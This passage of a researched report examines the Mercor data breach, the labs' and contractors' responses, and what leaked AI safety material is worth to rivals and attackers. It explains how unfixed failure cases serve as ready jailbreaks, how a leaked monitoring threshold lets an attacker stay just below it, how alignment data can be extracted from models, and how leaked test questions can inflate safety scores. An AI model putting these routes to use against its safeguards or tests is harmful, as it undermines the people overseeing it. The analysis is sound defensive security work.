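Even if the claimed total of 4 terabytes is right, it is a poor measure of the labs' exposure. Interviews and identity documents make up about 72% of it, because video takes up a lot of space. Guidelines and rubrics take up so little that, as plain text, thousands of documents as long as Surge's 83-page safety guidelines would fit in one gigabyte. The thieves could therefore have taken 4 terabytes without getting any safety data, and a much smaller theft could have included all of a client's safety data.

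To support its claims, Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor runs projects over Slack, as Katya's account describes, so the messages matter to clients if they are genuine. Outside analysts who looked at small samples reportedly found task files, scoring rubrics and revisions of those rubrics, but no client has confirmed this. Extortionists choose samples to frighten their victim, so a few files are a poor guide to the rest. Rubrics can also cover ordinary tasks such as grading a tax return, so their presence does not show that safety data was stolen.

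Whether Mercor paid a ransom is also unconfirmed. An anonymous article reports that it did, but the only source it names is Lapsus$, an extortion group that benefits if future victims believe earlier ones paid.

There is some doubt about who broke in. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* finds that the evidence points to TeamPCP rather than Lapsus$. Both may have been involved, since researchers at Wiz believe TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. More than one group may therefore hold copies of the stolen data.

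### How the labs responded

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach* reports that two people told WIRED about the pause. Meta made no public statement and did not reply to Benzinga, so its reasons can only be inferred. It may have feared that the thieves had its training methods, or wanted to stop sending new material until Mercor had secured its systems.

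There has been no report of Meta's return. In July, Dina (2026) still wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, and Meta was not among the top customers that Mercor later named to potential investors. In November, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, wrote that the company had built training data for "every frontier lab" over two years. That doesn't show whether Meta had returned, because Meta was a customer for part of that time. Meta could have resumed some work quietly.

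OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. A spokesperson said that the incident did not affect OpenAI's user data. This matters because vendors' contractors sometimes read real conversations with chatbots, but the statement does not cover guidelines, rubrics or unreleased plans. OpenAI has not published what it found about those.

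Anthropic did not comment publicly. The Next Web and GRC Report both wrote that it was looking into the breach, and The Next Web reported the same about Google. Neither company has described its exposure. By July, Bloomberg was reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic remained Mercor customers.

### The contractors' lawsuits

Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April, the day after it acknowledged the breach. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California. The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor of negligence, invasion of privacy and breach of an implied contract, among other things. They want compensation, including the cost of protecting themselves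 against fraud.

Plaintiffs in one early case say the theft affected more than 40,000 people, while those in other cases say only that it affected more than 100. The lower number probably reflects a legal threshold rather than an estimate, because federal courts can hear many class actions only if the class has at least 100 members.

Some plaintiffs also object to how much data Mercor collected. In *Ananthula v. Mercor*, filed on 21 April, the plaintiffs accuse the company of compiling background checks and AI-generated scores into profiles that workers could not properly see or correct, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. Hausfeld is one of the plaintiffs' law firms, so its page is an advocate's summary. Another suit relies on an Illinois law that requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. The suit also names LiteLLM and the compliance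 firm Delve as defendants, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach*.

The complaint in *Ananthula* alleges that Mercor's monitoring software took pictures of contractors' screens, and that the thieves stole data captured this way. This allegation should most concern the labs, because a contractor who is grading an answer has the rubric open, and often the guidelines and the model's answer too. A screenshot taken then would copy the client's material into a system meant for checking working hours. If the allegation is true, a lab that had kept its datasets out of Mercor's storage could still have lost some of their contents.

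By early December 2026, no ruling or settlement in these cases had become public. Courts often combine similar suits, but no order doing so had become public either. The allegations remain unproven. If the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand Mercor's investigation records, which might show more about the theft than the company has published. But those records may stay under seal, and a suit over Social Security numbers could be decided without establishing what happened to a lab's rubrics. No lab has publicly sued Mercor over the breach.

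### Why Mercor kept growing

Google and OpenAI were both leaving Scale within a week of Meta's investment. Mercor lost Meta's business but grew faster than before. According to the documents described by The Information, its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. Contractors reportedly receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, so the company would have kept roughly $180 million to $250 million of the half-year total.

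Foody's public statements suggest that sales did not slump in the spring. The total alone can't show this, because half of that period came before the theft. In early July he said that annualized revenue had doubled to $2 billion in four months, which puts it at $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, in early March. If Mercor billed that much in each of the first three months, its revenue was about $250 million in the first quarter and about $365 million in the second. This estimate is rough because companies calculate annualized revenue in different ways, but the spring would show a decline only if winter sales had been much higher than Foody's figures imply.

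Mercor's growth continued into the autumn. Foody reported gross sales of $250 million for the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year, and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). On 10 November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) does not mention the breach.

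Foody credits much of the recent growth to ordinary businesses that have started to test and train their own models. That can't explain the growth in the first half of the year, when customers other than makers of foundation models brought in only about $55 million. Businesses may have contributed more since the summer, but Mercor hasn't published a newer breakdown.

Contracts signed before the theft may have supported revenue in April and May, since a lab loses money by stopping a project halfway. They are a weak explanation for the record sales in the autumn, because OpenAI and Anthropic had by then had half a year to finish their work and switch to other vendors.

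The labs may also have investigated and found little damage, which would agree with Mercor's statement and explain why OpenAI and Anthropic stayed. But OpenAI kept its projects running while it was still investigating, so it can't have stayed at first because of the result. Neither lab has since published a finding of little damage.

The best-supported explanation is strong demand for expert work across the market. Handshake and Micro1 also grew quickly in 2026, although neither had to win back trust after a theft. Mercor could supply the specialized experts that OpenAI had found Scale lacked. Foody now claims a network of more than five million experts, though many of them probably have no current work. A lab that left Mercor would have had to find and train replacements while its competitors kept working.

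Leaving Mercor would also have achieved less than leaving Scale did, because Meta's continuing stake in Scale put each new project at risk. Changing vendors wouldn't recover whatever the thieves had taken from Mercor, and other vendors weren't clearly safer, given how many companies used LiteLLM. A client would still have had good reason to leave if it thought Mercor's security was unusually poor, and Meta may have thought so.

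Mercor's sales don't show how far the labs trust it with sensitive work. If a lab had moved its red-teaming to its own staff in April but doubled its orders for accounting tasks, Mercor's revenue would have risen. The company also still advertises the resources its clients share. Foody writes that labs and businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Shared infrastructure makes a vendor cheaper and quicker, but it may also let one intruder reach several clients' material. Foody doesn't describe how Mercor keeps that material separate.

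### The claim of a national security loss to China

Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, claimed that the breach was a national security loss to China. That would be true only if the thieves took valuable lab material and a Chinese company or government agency obtained it. The reported rubrics are some evidence that the thieves took such material, but nobody has confirmed how much they took or whose it was.

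No published evidence supports the second. The Next Web reports that Lapsus$ put the data up for auction, so a Chinese buyer, a criminal or a competing American lab could have bought it. Any of them would have good reason to keep the purchase secret, so the lack of a known sale is only mildly reassuring. Tan was right that the theft created a risk, but he went beyond the evidence by treating the loss as if it had already happened.

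The only reported link to a foreign state concerns a different attack. In late March, hackers whom Google's security researchers connect to North Korea tampered with another popular package, axios. Hartman says they may have used a credential stolen in TeamPCP's campaign, though investigators had not established where the credential came from. If so, credentials stolen in the campaign can reach governments, which would make Tan's concern more plausible but would not show that any of Mercor's data went to China.

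Chinese labs can also buy training data lawfully from American vendors, including Mercor. If the stolen rubrics resemble the ready-made products that vendors already sell in China, the theft would have saved a Chinese lab some money and caused Mercor and its clients a commercial loss. The theft of red-team prompts or failure cases from an American lab's work on cyberattacks would be more serious, because no vendor could legitimately sell those. No report on the breach lists such material among the stolen files.

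The personal records may interest a foreign intelligence service at least as much as the training data that Tan's claim is about. If Lapsus$ has what it claims, the files show which doctors, lawyers and engineers applied to train American AI models, along with their faces, voices and passports. An agency could use the files to choose people to recruit, or to apply for a vendor's next confidential project under a real expert's name. The records could also stay useful longer than a leaked rubric, which a lab can replace within weeks, because the experts can't change their faces or voices.

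## What exposed safety material is worth to a rival or an attacker

The harm the Mercor theft did to the labs depends partly on how much of the stolen material they had already published. A leaked rule is worth little if anyone can read it on the lab's website or discover it by asking the chatbot a few questions. A leaked weakness loses most of its value to attackers once the lab has fixed it. The value also depends on whether a competing lab or an attacker holds the material.

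### What the labs already publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. A user can't override the ban on helping to make a bomb, for example, but can override the default against abusive language by asking the model for a roast. The spec also includes sample prompts with good and bad answers.

OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec does not cover its whole training process or "every internal policy distinction", and leaves out most of the monitoring and enforcement around the model. OpenAI deliberately includes few examples and covers rarer situations with larger sets of tests.

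Hard cases are probably the most informative thing that public documents leave out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with the previous one and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A vendor can't leave those cases open because its contractors have to rate them, so its guidelines may be most detailed where the public document is vaguest.

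Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* explains values more than it lists rules, though it includes a few absolute limits, such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic has released the text for anyone to use without permission. The constitution also describes separate guidelines that Anthropic may give Claude on subjects such as medical advice, cybersecurity requests and attempts to bypass safeguards. Someone planning a cyberattack would learn more from a page explaining which hacking questions Claude should treat as legitimate research than from the whole constitution.

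Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended. Anthropic promises to be open about how its models' behavior differs from what it intended, for example in its system cards. OpenAI publishes a set of test scenarios called Model Spec Evals and a chart of how well its models comply with each section of the Model Spec. Such figures show the public roughly how often a model breaks a rule, but they don't give an attacker the full list of prompts that made it do so.

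### Guidelines and rubrics

Guidelines show where a model should start to refuse and what it may still offer. An attacker can learn much of this by testing the model. Surge's leaked rule on break-ins, for instance, allows general explanations but not instructions, which anyone could find out by asking a chatbot for both.

A leak is more valuable when the rule concerns something users can't see. Suppose a lab suspends an account after five suspicious questions about nerve agents in a week. An attacker might lose a dozen accounts before working out that limit, but could simply read it in a leaked manual. Most contractors wouldn't need to know the limit, though those who review flagged conversations might.

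A competing lab would gain less from exposed guidelines than an attacker would, because it can start from the published documents for free. The guidelines would mainly save it time settling borderline cases.

Guidelines lose their value slowly, even when the lab revises them often. OpenAI issued versions of the Spec on 18 August and 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The October version was reorganized around five values and dropped most of the detailed advice on style. But the most serious prohibitions stayed the same, and Mowshowitz judged the two versions similar both philosophically and in practice. A confidential copy of the August rules would still have been a good guide in November.

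A leaked draft can also reveal what a lab is planning. OpenAI usually aims for its guidelines to describe behavior up to three months ahead of its current models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company's models did not yet fully reflect the October update when it appeared. A competitor with an early draft would learn about the change sooner, but that advantage would end when OpenAI published the update.

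Rubrics are more useful to a competing lab than to an attacker because they state how much each criterion counts. A lab training its own model on similar tasks can immediately use the rubrics to score the model's answers. This would apply to the rubrics that outside analysts reportedly saw among Mercor's stolen files, provided the competitor wanted the same skills. An attacker learns less, mainly which details would fail an answer outright. A rubric loses its training value when a model earns full marks on nearly every attempt, because the scores no longer distinguish a good attempt from a better one.

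### Preference data

A preference record shows which answer a contractor chose, but not why. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could work out the reasons. The method looks for the list c of at most n written principles that maximizes agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), where p_o is the set of original choices and p_M(c) is the set of choices a model M makes when it follows the list.

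In this method, a language model reads each pair of answers and proposes principles that would explain the choice between them, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the ones that best predict the choices form the final list.

The researchers first invented 30 pairs of answers based on three rules, including preferences for cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The recovered principles often closely matched the rules. For a harder test, they recovered principles from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a public set of human judgments, after reversing every choice so that the model couldn't succeed by relying on its own preferences. On 65 other reversed pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the choices without the principles and 66% with them. When the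 researchers repeated the test with 324 pairs for recovering the principles and another 324 for testing them, the figures were 34% and 61%, so a larger sample did not improve the principles.

The reversed data resembles data from a lab with unusual preferences, and a thief would learn most from such a lab's data. If a lab wanted roughly what every other lab wants, a competitor would learn little from the recovered principles. Those principles might also differ from the rules the contractors followed, because several lists of principles can explain the same choices equally well.

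In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 18 combinations of datasets and models. The recovered principles predicted about 65% of unseen choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Part of the difficulty was combining the principles. A language model that weighed them without a fixed rule agreed with a simple majority vote among them only 73% of the time.

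A leaked rubric might use points to show how a lab ranks "be helpful" against "avoid harm" when the two conflict, which a list of principles does not do. That ranking would be useful to a competitor because it is hard to recover from preference data alone. However, none of the datasets in this study is mainly about refusals, and a lab's firmest safety rules might be easier to recover because contractors apply them more consistently.

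Preference data reveals much more when it includes contractors' comments. *RLBFF* (2025) used a public dataset in which more than 7,000 people had written paragraph-length feedback on answers to 40,821 prompts. The researchers had a language model extract principles from the comments and cite a supporting passage for each one, because it otherwise tended to make principles up. OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily also write critiques, so a leak of such files could expose why they preferred an answer as well as which one they chose.

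A competing lab may not care about the reasons behind the stolen choices. It could train a reward model on the choices directly, or combine that with rules extracted from them, as *AutoRule* (2025) did. *AutoRule* drew on 256 examples from a public set of nearly 64,000 and used the extracted rules as rewards in training. Since large public sets already exist, the stolen data would be worth most in fields where experts are expensive, such as medicine. It also loses value as models improve, because a model learns little from a choice between two mediocre answers if it already writes better ones.

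### Training data recovered from the model itself

A competitor may be able to extract some training examples from a trained model, without getting them from a vendor. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using models whose weights and training data are public. They prompted the models with only the markers that normally open a user's turn, which appear mainly in the later stages of training. The models then generated questions and answers, many of them very close to real training examples.

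The researchers could tell which outputs were real training examples and which the model had invented because they had the original data to compare. A check for matching text found almost nothing, since small changes in wording or numbers hid the resemblance. When they compared meaning instead, they found at least ten times as much. An attacker without the training data could not make this comparison, and so would not know which outputs were real.

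That uncertainty may not matter to a competitor who only wants usable data. The researchers generated about 930,000 examples from OLMo 2, an open model, trained a smaller version of it on them, and compared the result with the same smaller model trained on the original data. The model trained on generated examples scored similarly on most of eight benchmarks and slightly higher on some, such as school mathematics (78% against 74%). It did much worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%), its largest loss. None of the benchmarks measured whether the model refused dangerous requests, so the experiment does not show that safety training can be copied this way.

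The method does not work directly on closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude, because users can't control those markers. But users can still extract text from a closed model. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, a member of the online forum LessWrong, recovered a long document about Claude's character and values from Claude Opus 4.5. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training and called Weiss's version "pretty faithful" to the original (The Decoder, *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*). Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

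Competitors can also copy a model's behavior by collecting its answers and training on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US congressional committee, according to Just Security. These are claims by competitors, and they concern the models' abilities more than their safeguards. If they are true, a lab that wants to copy a competitor's style of answering can collect much more material from the model itself than from most vendors' files.

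These routes don't expose everything a vendor holds. A model can reproduce only what was in its training data, and a lab deliberately keeps its private test questions out of that data. Failures the lab hasn't fixed may also be missing, or may appear without a corrected answer. An outsider could find some of the same failures by attacking the model, but could not get the lab's own list by extracting training data.

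### Red-team prompts and failure cases

Red-team prompts show which attacks a lab thought worth trying. Public collections of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, already include many obvious prompts, so the new material in a leak is mostly inventive prompts and prompts written for a particular product.

An attacker who gets a list of prompts without results still has to test them to find one that works. If 4% of the prompts succeed, this takes 25 attempts on average, and any attempt could get the account suspended. Failure cases remove this search because each pairs a prompt with the bad answer it produced. An unfixed case is the most dangerous item a vendor can lose, because someone with no skill can use it the same day.

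Fixing the fault makes that exact prompt useless against the updated model, but the contractor's note on why it worked may still help in finding related weaknesses. If the lab has released the model's weights for download, people can also keep running the old version, on which the prompt still works.

A competing lab gains from both fixed and unfixed cases because it can try them on its own model, which may have the same faults, and repair what it finds. This would be an unfair saving at another company's expense, but it could make the competitor's users safer.

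### Private test questions

Vendors may also write questions for private tests, which a lab uses to measure a model and keeps out of the model's training data. Anyone who sees the questions can tell which dangers the lab checks for and which it doesn't. The main damage from a leak is that the lab can learn less about its own model from the test, and this can happen without anyone intending harm.

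Suppose a lab has a 500-question safety test and won't release a model that scores below 85%. Its new model would handle 80% of such questions properly. If 200 of the questions have leaked into the model's training data and it has learned to handle all of them properly, it scores 100% on those and 80% on the other 300, or 88% overall. The lab then releases a model that should have failed.

Leaked test questions can get into training data when somebody posts them online and the lab collects the page. They could also arrive through the vendor, if a contractor who worked on the test later reuses its ideas in training examples. Searching the training data for exact copies is not enough to find them. In one of Barbero and colleagues' examples, two versions of a mathematics problem differed only in their answer options. A text comparison scored their similarity at 0.70, below the usual 0.9 threshold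 for a copy, while a comparison of meaning scored it at 0.99.

The damage from exposed safety test questions lasts until the lab replaces them, because any model trained on them may score too well. To track whether safety is improving, the lab must also run older models on the new questions. A competitor could train on stolen questions to look good in a comparison, but only if the test's owner or an outside evaluator used those questions to compare companies.

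### A ranking by sensitivity

The following order is a judgment about how much harm a typical leak of each kind could do. The research does not measure that harm directly.

| Material, most sensitive first | Who could gain most | How long the leak matters |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed failure cases | Attackers | Until the lab fixes the fault, or indefinitely for downloaded models |
| Private test questions | Anyone who wants a model to look safer than it is | Until the lab replaces the questions |
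| Red-team prompts without results | Attackers | Until the lab fixes the weaknesses they target |
| Unpublished guidelines | Attackers, and to a lesser extent competing labs | Often through several model releases |
| Rubrics | Competing labs | Until models do well on the task |
| Preference data | Competing labs | Until models clearly outperform the answers compared |

Private tests rank above red-team prompts because a lab may not notice that a test has stopped working and could then release an unsafe model to millions of people. The order of the middle rows is less certain, because an unpublished guideline about monitoring could help an attacker for longer than a hundred prompts would if the lab fixed the weaknesses they exploit within a week.

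The subject of exposed safety material can also matter more than its type. A rubric listing the technical details that a correct answer about a pathogen should contain could be more dangerous than a record of an unfixed failure in which a chatbot swears at a user. A lab that protected files only by type of material would miss this difference in risk.

### An invented leak

Suppose a lab has 40 safety rules, of which it has published 30, and a vendor has recorded 2,000 failure cases, of which the lab has fixed 1,400. An intruder who stole everything could truthfully advertise 40 safety rules and 2,000 attacks that had worked at some point. That would greatly overstate what an attacker could use, because only 10 of the rules are unpublished and only 600 of the failures are unfixed.

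On the day of the leak, the thief learns 10 rules that were not public and gets 600 prompts that still work. Before its next model release, the lab rewrites 2 of the 10 rules and fixes 450 of the 600 faults. Training can also bring old faults back. OpenAI acknowledges this in general terms, saying that training can accidentally teach behavior contrary to the Spec. If 5% of the 1,400 fixed cases return, that adds 70 working prompts to the 150 the lab hasn't fixed.

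| What the leak provides | On the day | After the next release |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate rules that the lab had not published | 10 | 8 |
| Prompts that work against the lab's newest model | 600 | 220 |
| Cases that a competing lab can try on its own model | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In this example, the rules keep 80% of their value and the working prompts keep about 37%. An attacker's chances fall proportionally less than the prompts' value, because one working prompt may be enough. If 1% of the cases concern explosives, an attacker interested in explosives has about six working prompts on the day of the leak and about two after the release.

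If the lab knew which cases the intruder had taken, it could fix those first and reduce the danger faster. But if the vendor's logs don't show which files the intruder opened, the lab has to treat every unfixed case as public. The 600 cases may come from far fewer underlying weaknesses. If one flaw in how the model treats fictional stories accounts for 200 of them, a single good fix could remove all 200.

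### Whether safeguards should survive disclosure

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers on this principle. By the same reasoning, a lab should be able to publish its chatbot's rule against helping with nerve agents and still rely on the chatbot to refuse. If the refusal works only while users don't know the rule's exact wording, the chatbot is badly protected.

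Labs also have practical reasons not to depend on secret rules. Surge's safety guidelines were accessible through a public link for an unknown period, and Weiss extracted Anthropic's document from the model itself. Even without a leak, attackers can gradually learn the limits of a fixed safeguard through repeated attempts, as *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) argues. Publishing the rules also lets users tell whether a strange refusal is a mistake or what the lab intended, and object to rules they think are wrong.

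The comparison with ciphers has a weakness, however, because a chatbot's safeguards have no key, and nobody has shown that they are comparably hard to break. A good cipher's users can publish its design because finding the key would take an impractical amount of computing, and they can quickly replace a stolen key. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that research has found attack detectors often fail against attackers who know how they work.

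That finding concerns the internal workings of detectors, which a contractor's guidelines would not normally describe. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) is closer to the case of a leaked rule, since its defense applies a specific rule to each prompt. The paper treats an attacker who knows the rule as the worst case and claims no protection against one, but it does not test that case. How much a leaked written rule helps an attacker therefore remains uncertain, though it would be unwise to assume that it doesn't help at all.

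The case for disclosure is strongest for rules about what a model should and shouldn't do. Users need to know these rules, attackers can find many of them anyway, and the labs have already published a great deal without making their chatbots unusable. The case is weaker for monitoring thresholds, such as the invented limit of five questions about nerve agents, because an honest user rarely needs the number and an attacker could stay just below it.

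Publishing an unfixed failure gives people a working attack before the lab can stop it. Software companies face the same problem, so security researchers commonly report a flaw to the company privately and publish it after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. A deadline is harder to apply to a model, since a fix may require new training and a slightly different prompt may still work. But without any deadline, a lab could use secrecy to hide a serious fault that it had ignored for a year. The lab could at least publish how many serious failures remain unfixed and how old they are, which would put pressure on it to fix them without helping an attacker much.

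Private tests need to stay secret for as long as the lab uses them, however good its safeguards are. The lab can still publish the subjects, the scoring method and a few sample questions so that outsiders can judge whether the test is sensible. Once it retires the questions, it can release the remaining ones, and other labs can use them to look for faults in their own models.

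## How labs limit what vendors and contractors can see

A lab can't hide its failure cases or private test questions from the people it pays to write them, but it can limit how much each person sees, which computer they see it on, and how long the vendor keeps the material. Most of the public evidence of these limits comes from OpenAI's terms for its suppliers and Mercor's help pages for its contractors. These documents describe the rules but don't show how well people follow them.

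### Accounts in one person's name

The most basic control is to require individual accounts instead of links that anyone can open. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require single sign-on, which puts every tool behind one central login, and a second proof of identity besides the password. Suppliers must also verify workers' identities, give them only the access their jobs need, review that access at least every quarter, and remove it within one business day when someone leaves or transfers. If Scale AI had protected its Google Docs this way, a stranger with a forwarded link would have reached a login page instead of the document.

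Mercor's contractors log in to Slack and Google Drive through Okta, a commercial sign-on service, according to Mercor's *Okta access*. Each contractor may have only one account, in their own name. Since 17 July 2026, Mercor has also blocked sign-ins through VPNs, which banned workers had used to get back into Scale's Google program. The block can also affect honest contractors. According to Mercor's *Account security conduct*, it applies to iCloud Private Relay, a privacy feature that many Apple subscribers have on by default, and Mercor grants no individual exceptions.

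The rules leave some gaps. OpenAI wants suppliers to link every "privileged" action to a named individual, which mainly means the actions of administrators. A supplier could meet that requirement without recording when a contractor opens the guidelines, because that is ordinary work. At Mercor, a contractor's Okta account stays active until all of their contracts end. Mercor would have to remove access to a finished project separately, and its help page doesn't explain whether it does. No login system can stop an authorized contractor from photographing the screen.

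### Managed devices

OpenAI's supplier terms call for central management of every computer that handles its data, which lets an employer install security updates, block USB drives and erase a stolen machine's disk. But Mercor's contractors may work on several personal devices, according to Mercor's *Use Insightful*. OpenAI may have agreed to an exception, or Mercor may meet the requirement in some other way on OpenAI's projects. Neither company has explained this publicly.

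A secure browser is one possible compromise because it can block copying and downloading inside the browser without restricting the rest of a personal computer. Mercor's document *Island browser* confirms that some projects use one, but doesn't specify which projects or which restrictions Mercor has turned on.

Supplying laptops would give a vendor more control, but it works poorly for short jobs. At an assumed $800 each, laptops for the 30,000 contractors Mercor hired in 2025 would have cost $24 million. Katya's first project paused after two days, so a laptop might have arrived after the work stopped.

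OpenAI has stricter rules for some other outside workers. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) ban personal computers unless OpenAI approves them in writing, and require subcontractors to be able to wipe a machine remotely. The measures cover firms that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. Nothing public shows that OpenAI applies them to data vendors.

### Work inside the lab's own software

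A lab can also have contractors work in its own tool. Contractors open prompts and save their ratings on the lab's servers, and the vendor recruits, trains and pays them without storing the dataset. Someone who broke into the vendor's file storage would not find the prompts. The lab could also show one prompt at a time, record who opened it, and close the whole project at once.

OpenAI appears to have some of Mercor's contractors work directly in its own software. Mercor tells contractors that some projects use a tool called Feather, which has its own login outside Okta. OpenAI applied to register Feather as a trademark for a data labeling service, according to Tom's Guide's *What is OpenAI Feather*. The shared name suggests that the tool is OpenAI's, but it doesn't show how much of the contractors' work takes place there.

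The lab has to build and maintain such a tool and let the vendor's reviewers in to check quality. It also has to give thousands of outsiders a login to one of its own systems, so it must keep that system well away from its models and research. Some material may still end up with the vendor. Mercor usually shares a project's onboarding document in Slack or on the contract page, even when the work happens in another company's tool. If the guidelines are shared the same way, the vendor will still have them, even though the lab has protected its prompts.

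### Hidden model identity

Vendors often don't tell contractors whose model they are training. Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák*, a Hungarian summary of a Guardian investigation, reports that Scale's workers, ten of whom spoke to the Guardian, had no clear idea which model they were training or how their work would be used. OpenAI's supplier terms don't require this secrecy, so it is unclear whether labs ask for it or vendors choose it.

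Hiding the client's identity makes a leaked page harder to attribute, though logos and chatbot responses revealed the clients behind Scale's codenames. It also makes conflicts of interest harder to notice. OpenAI's professional services rules bar people assigned to its work from doing similar work for another AI lab at the same time without written approval. A contractor who didn't know who the client was could not tell whether they were complying with such a rule. The vendor could check for conflicts among its own projects, but a dermatologist who has signed up with two vendors might be rating answers for two competing labs without anyone knowing.

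### Splitting the work

Compartmentalization means dividing work so that no person or firm sees more of it than the task needs. Vendors compartmentalize work by client. OpenAI requires suppliers to keep its data logically separate from other customers' data, and Mercor gives projects separate Slack workspaces. No lab is publicly known to have described splitting a single set of red-team prompts among vendors, so the following example is invented.

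If a lab divides 12,000 red-team prompts equally among 4 vendors with 50 contractors each, and every prompt gets one rating, each contractor rates 60 prompts. If the lab wants three ratings per prompt, all from the same vendor, each contractor rates 180. In both cases, every contractor has the full guidelines, because any prompt they rate could involve any of the rules.

| Source of the leak | Prompts exposed | Guidelines exposed |
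|---|---|---|
| One contractor, one rating per prompt | 60 (0.5%) | All |
| One contractor, three ratings per prompt | 180 (1.5%) | All |
| One vendor | 3,000 (25%) | All |

If each of the 200 contractors independently has a 1% chance of leaking everything they can see, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and a single leak exposes the guidelines. But on average only two contractors leak, so with one rating per prompt they expose 120 prompts, or 1% of the set. With three ratings per prompt, the average rises to about 360. Splitting the work protects the prompts because a contractor can rate one without seeing the rest, but every contractor needs the guidelines.

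The percentages somewhat overstate the protection, because anyone who sees a working attack can write variations on it. A lab could reduce this risk by giving each family of attacks to a different team, so that one leak reveals one method thoroughly instead of a little about every method. This would be most worthwhile for failure cases the lab hasn't fixed.

Real projects can be much larger than the invented one. Business Insider (2026) reported on an OpenAI project run through Handshake AI that had employed about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers to invent personas and write tasks resembling real office work. Its reporters reviewed dozens of pages of documents, including step-by-step instructions. If 3,500 people have the instructions and each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them on, there is about a 97% chance that somebody will. A lab should assume that instructions for a project of this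 size will become public.

### How splitting harms consistency

Splitting the work between vendors makes it harder to tell whether contractors are applying the rules in the same way. If one vendor's contractors mark 40% of answers as unsafe and another's mark 20%, the first vendor may be stricter, or it may have received harder prompts. The lab can't tell which, because no prompt went to both.

To find out, the lab could send the same 600 prompts to all four vendors and divide the remaining 11,400 evenly among them. Each vendor would then see 3,450 prompts, or about 29% of the set instead of 25%. That is a small increase in exposure for a useful check, provided the lab doesn't choose its most sensitive prompts as the shared ones.

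Scale used a related check when it collected preference data for OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model released in 2019. OpenAI wanted about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes, which left no time for the usual repeated ratings. According to Scale AI's *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*, the company had trusted labelers create "golden" tasks, which it hid among the ordinary tasks to check quality. Good golden tasks are worth reusing, so more people see each one than see an ordinary task.

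A lab could also split the guidelines, for instance by giving the rules on weapons to one team and those on self-harm to another. But a user who asks which household chemicals are deadly may be planning a murder, thinking of suicide or worrying about a toddler. A contractor who had only the weapons rules might follow them exactly and still teach the model the wrong response, by rewarding a flat refusal where the self-harm rules call for sympathy and a helpline.

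### Several vendors instead of one

AI labs mostly cite supply and skill when explaining their choice of vendors, as OpenAI did when it moved away from Scale. No lab has publicly said that it uses several vendors to keep secrets.

Splitting work among vendors has a mixed effect on secrecy. Suppose a lab has 12,000 prompts, and each vendor independently has a 5% chance a year of a breach that exposes everything it holds. With one vendor, the lab has a 5% chance of all 12,000 prompts being exposed, for an average of 600 a year. With four vendors holding 3,000 prompts each, the average is still 600, but exposure of the whole set becomes very unlikely. The chance of the guidelines being exposed rises from 5% to about 19%, because every vendor has a copy.

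This calculation assumes that breaches at different vendors are independent. The LiteLLM attack shows why that may be too optimistic, since several vendors could install the same compromised software on the same morning. Using several vendors does reliably make it easier to leave one. Google could quickly plan its departure from Scale partly because it had already been looking for alternatives.

### Marked copies

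A lab could give each contractor a slightly different copy of the guidelines. For example, one sentence could end in either "must refuse" or "has to refuse". Eight sentences with two versions each allow 2^8, or 256, different copies, enough for all 200 contractors in the invented project. If a copy appears online, the lab can compare those eight sentences with its records to find out whose copy it was.

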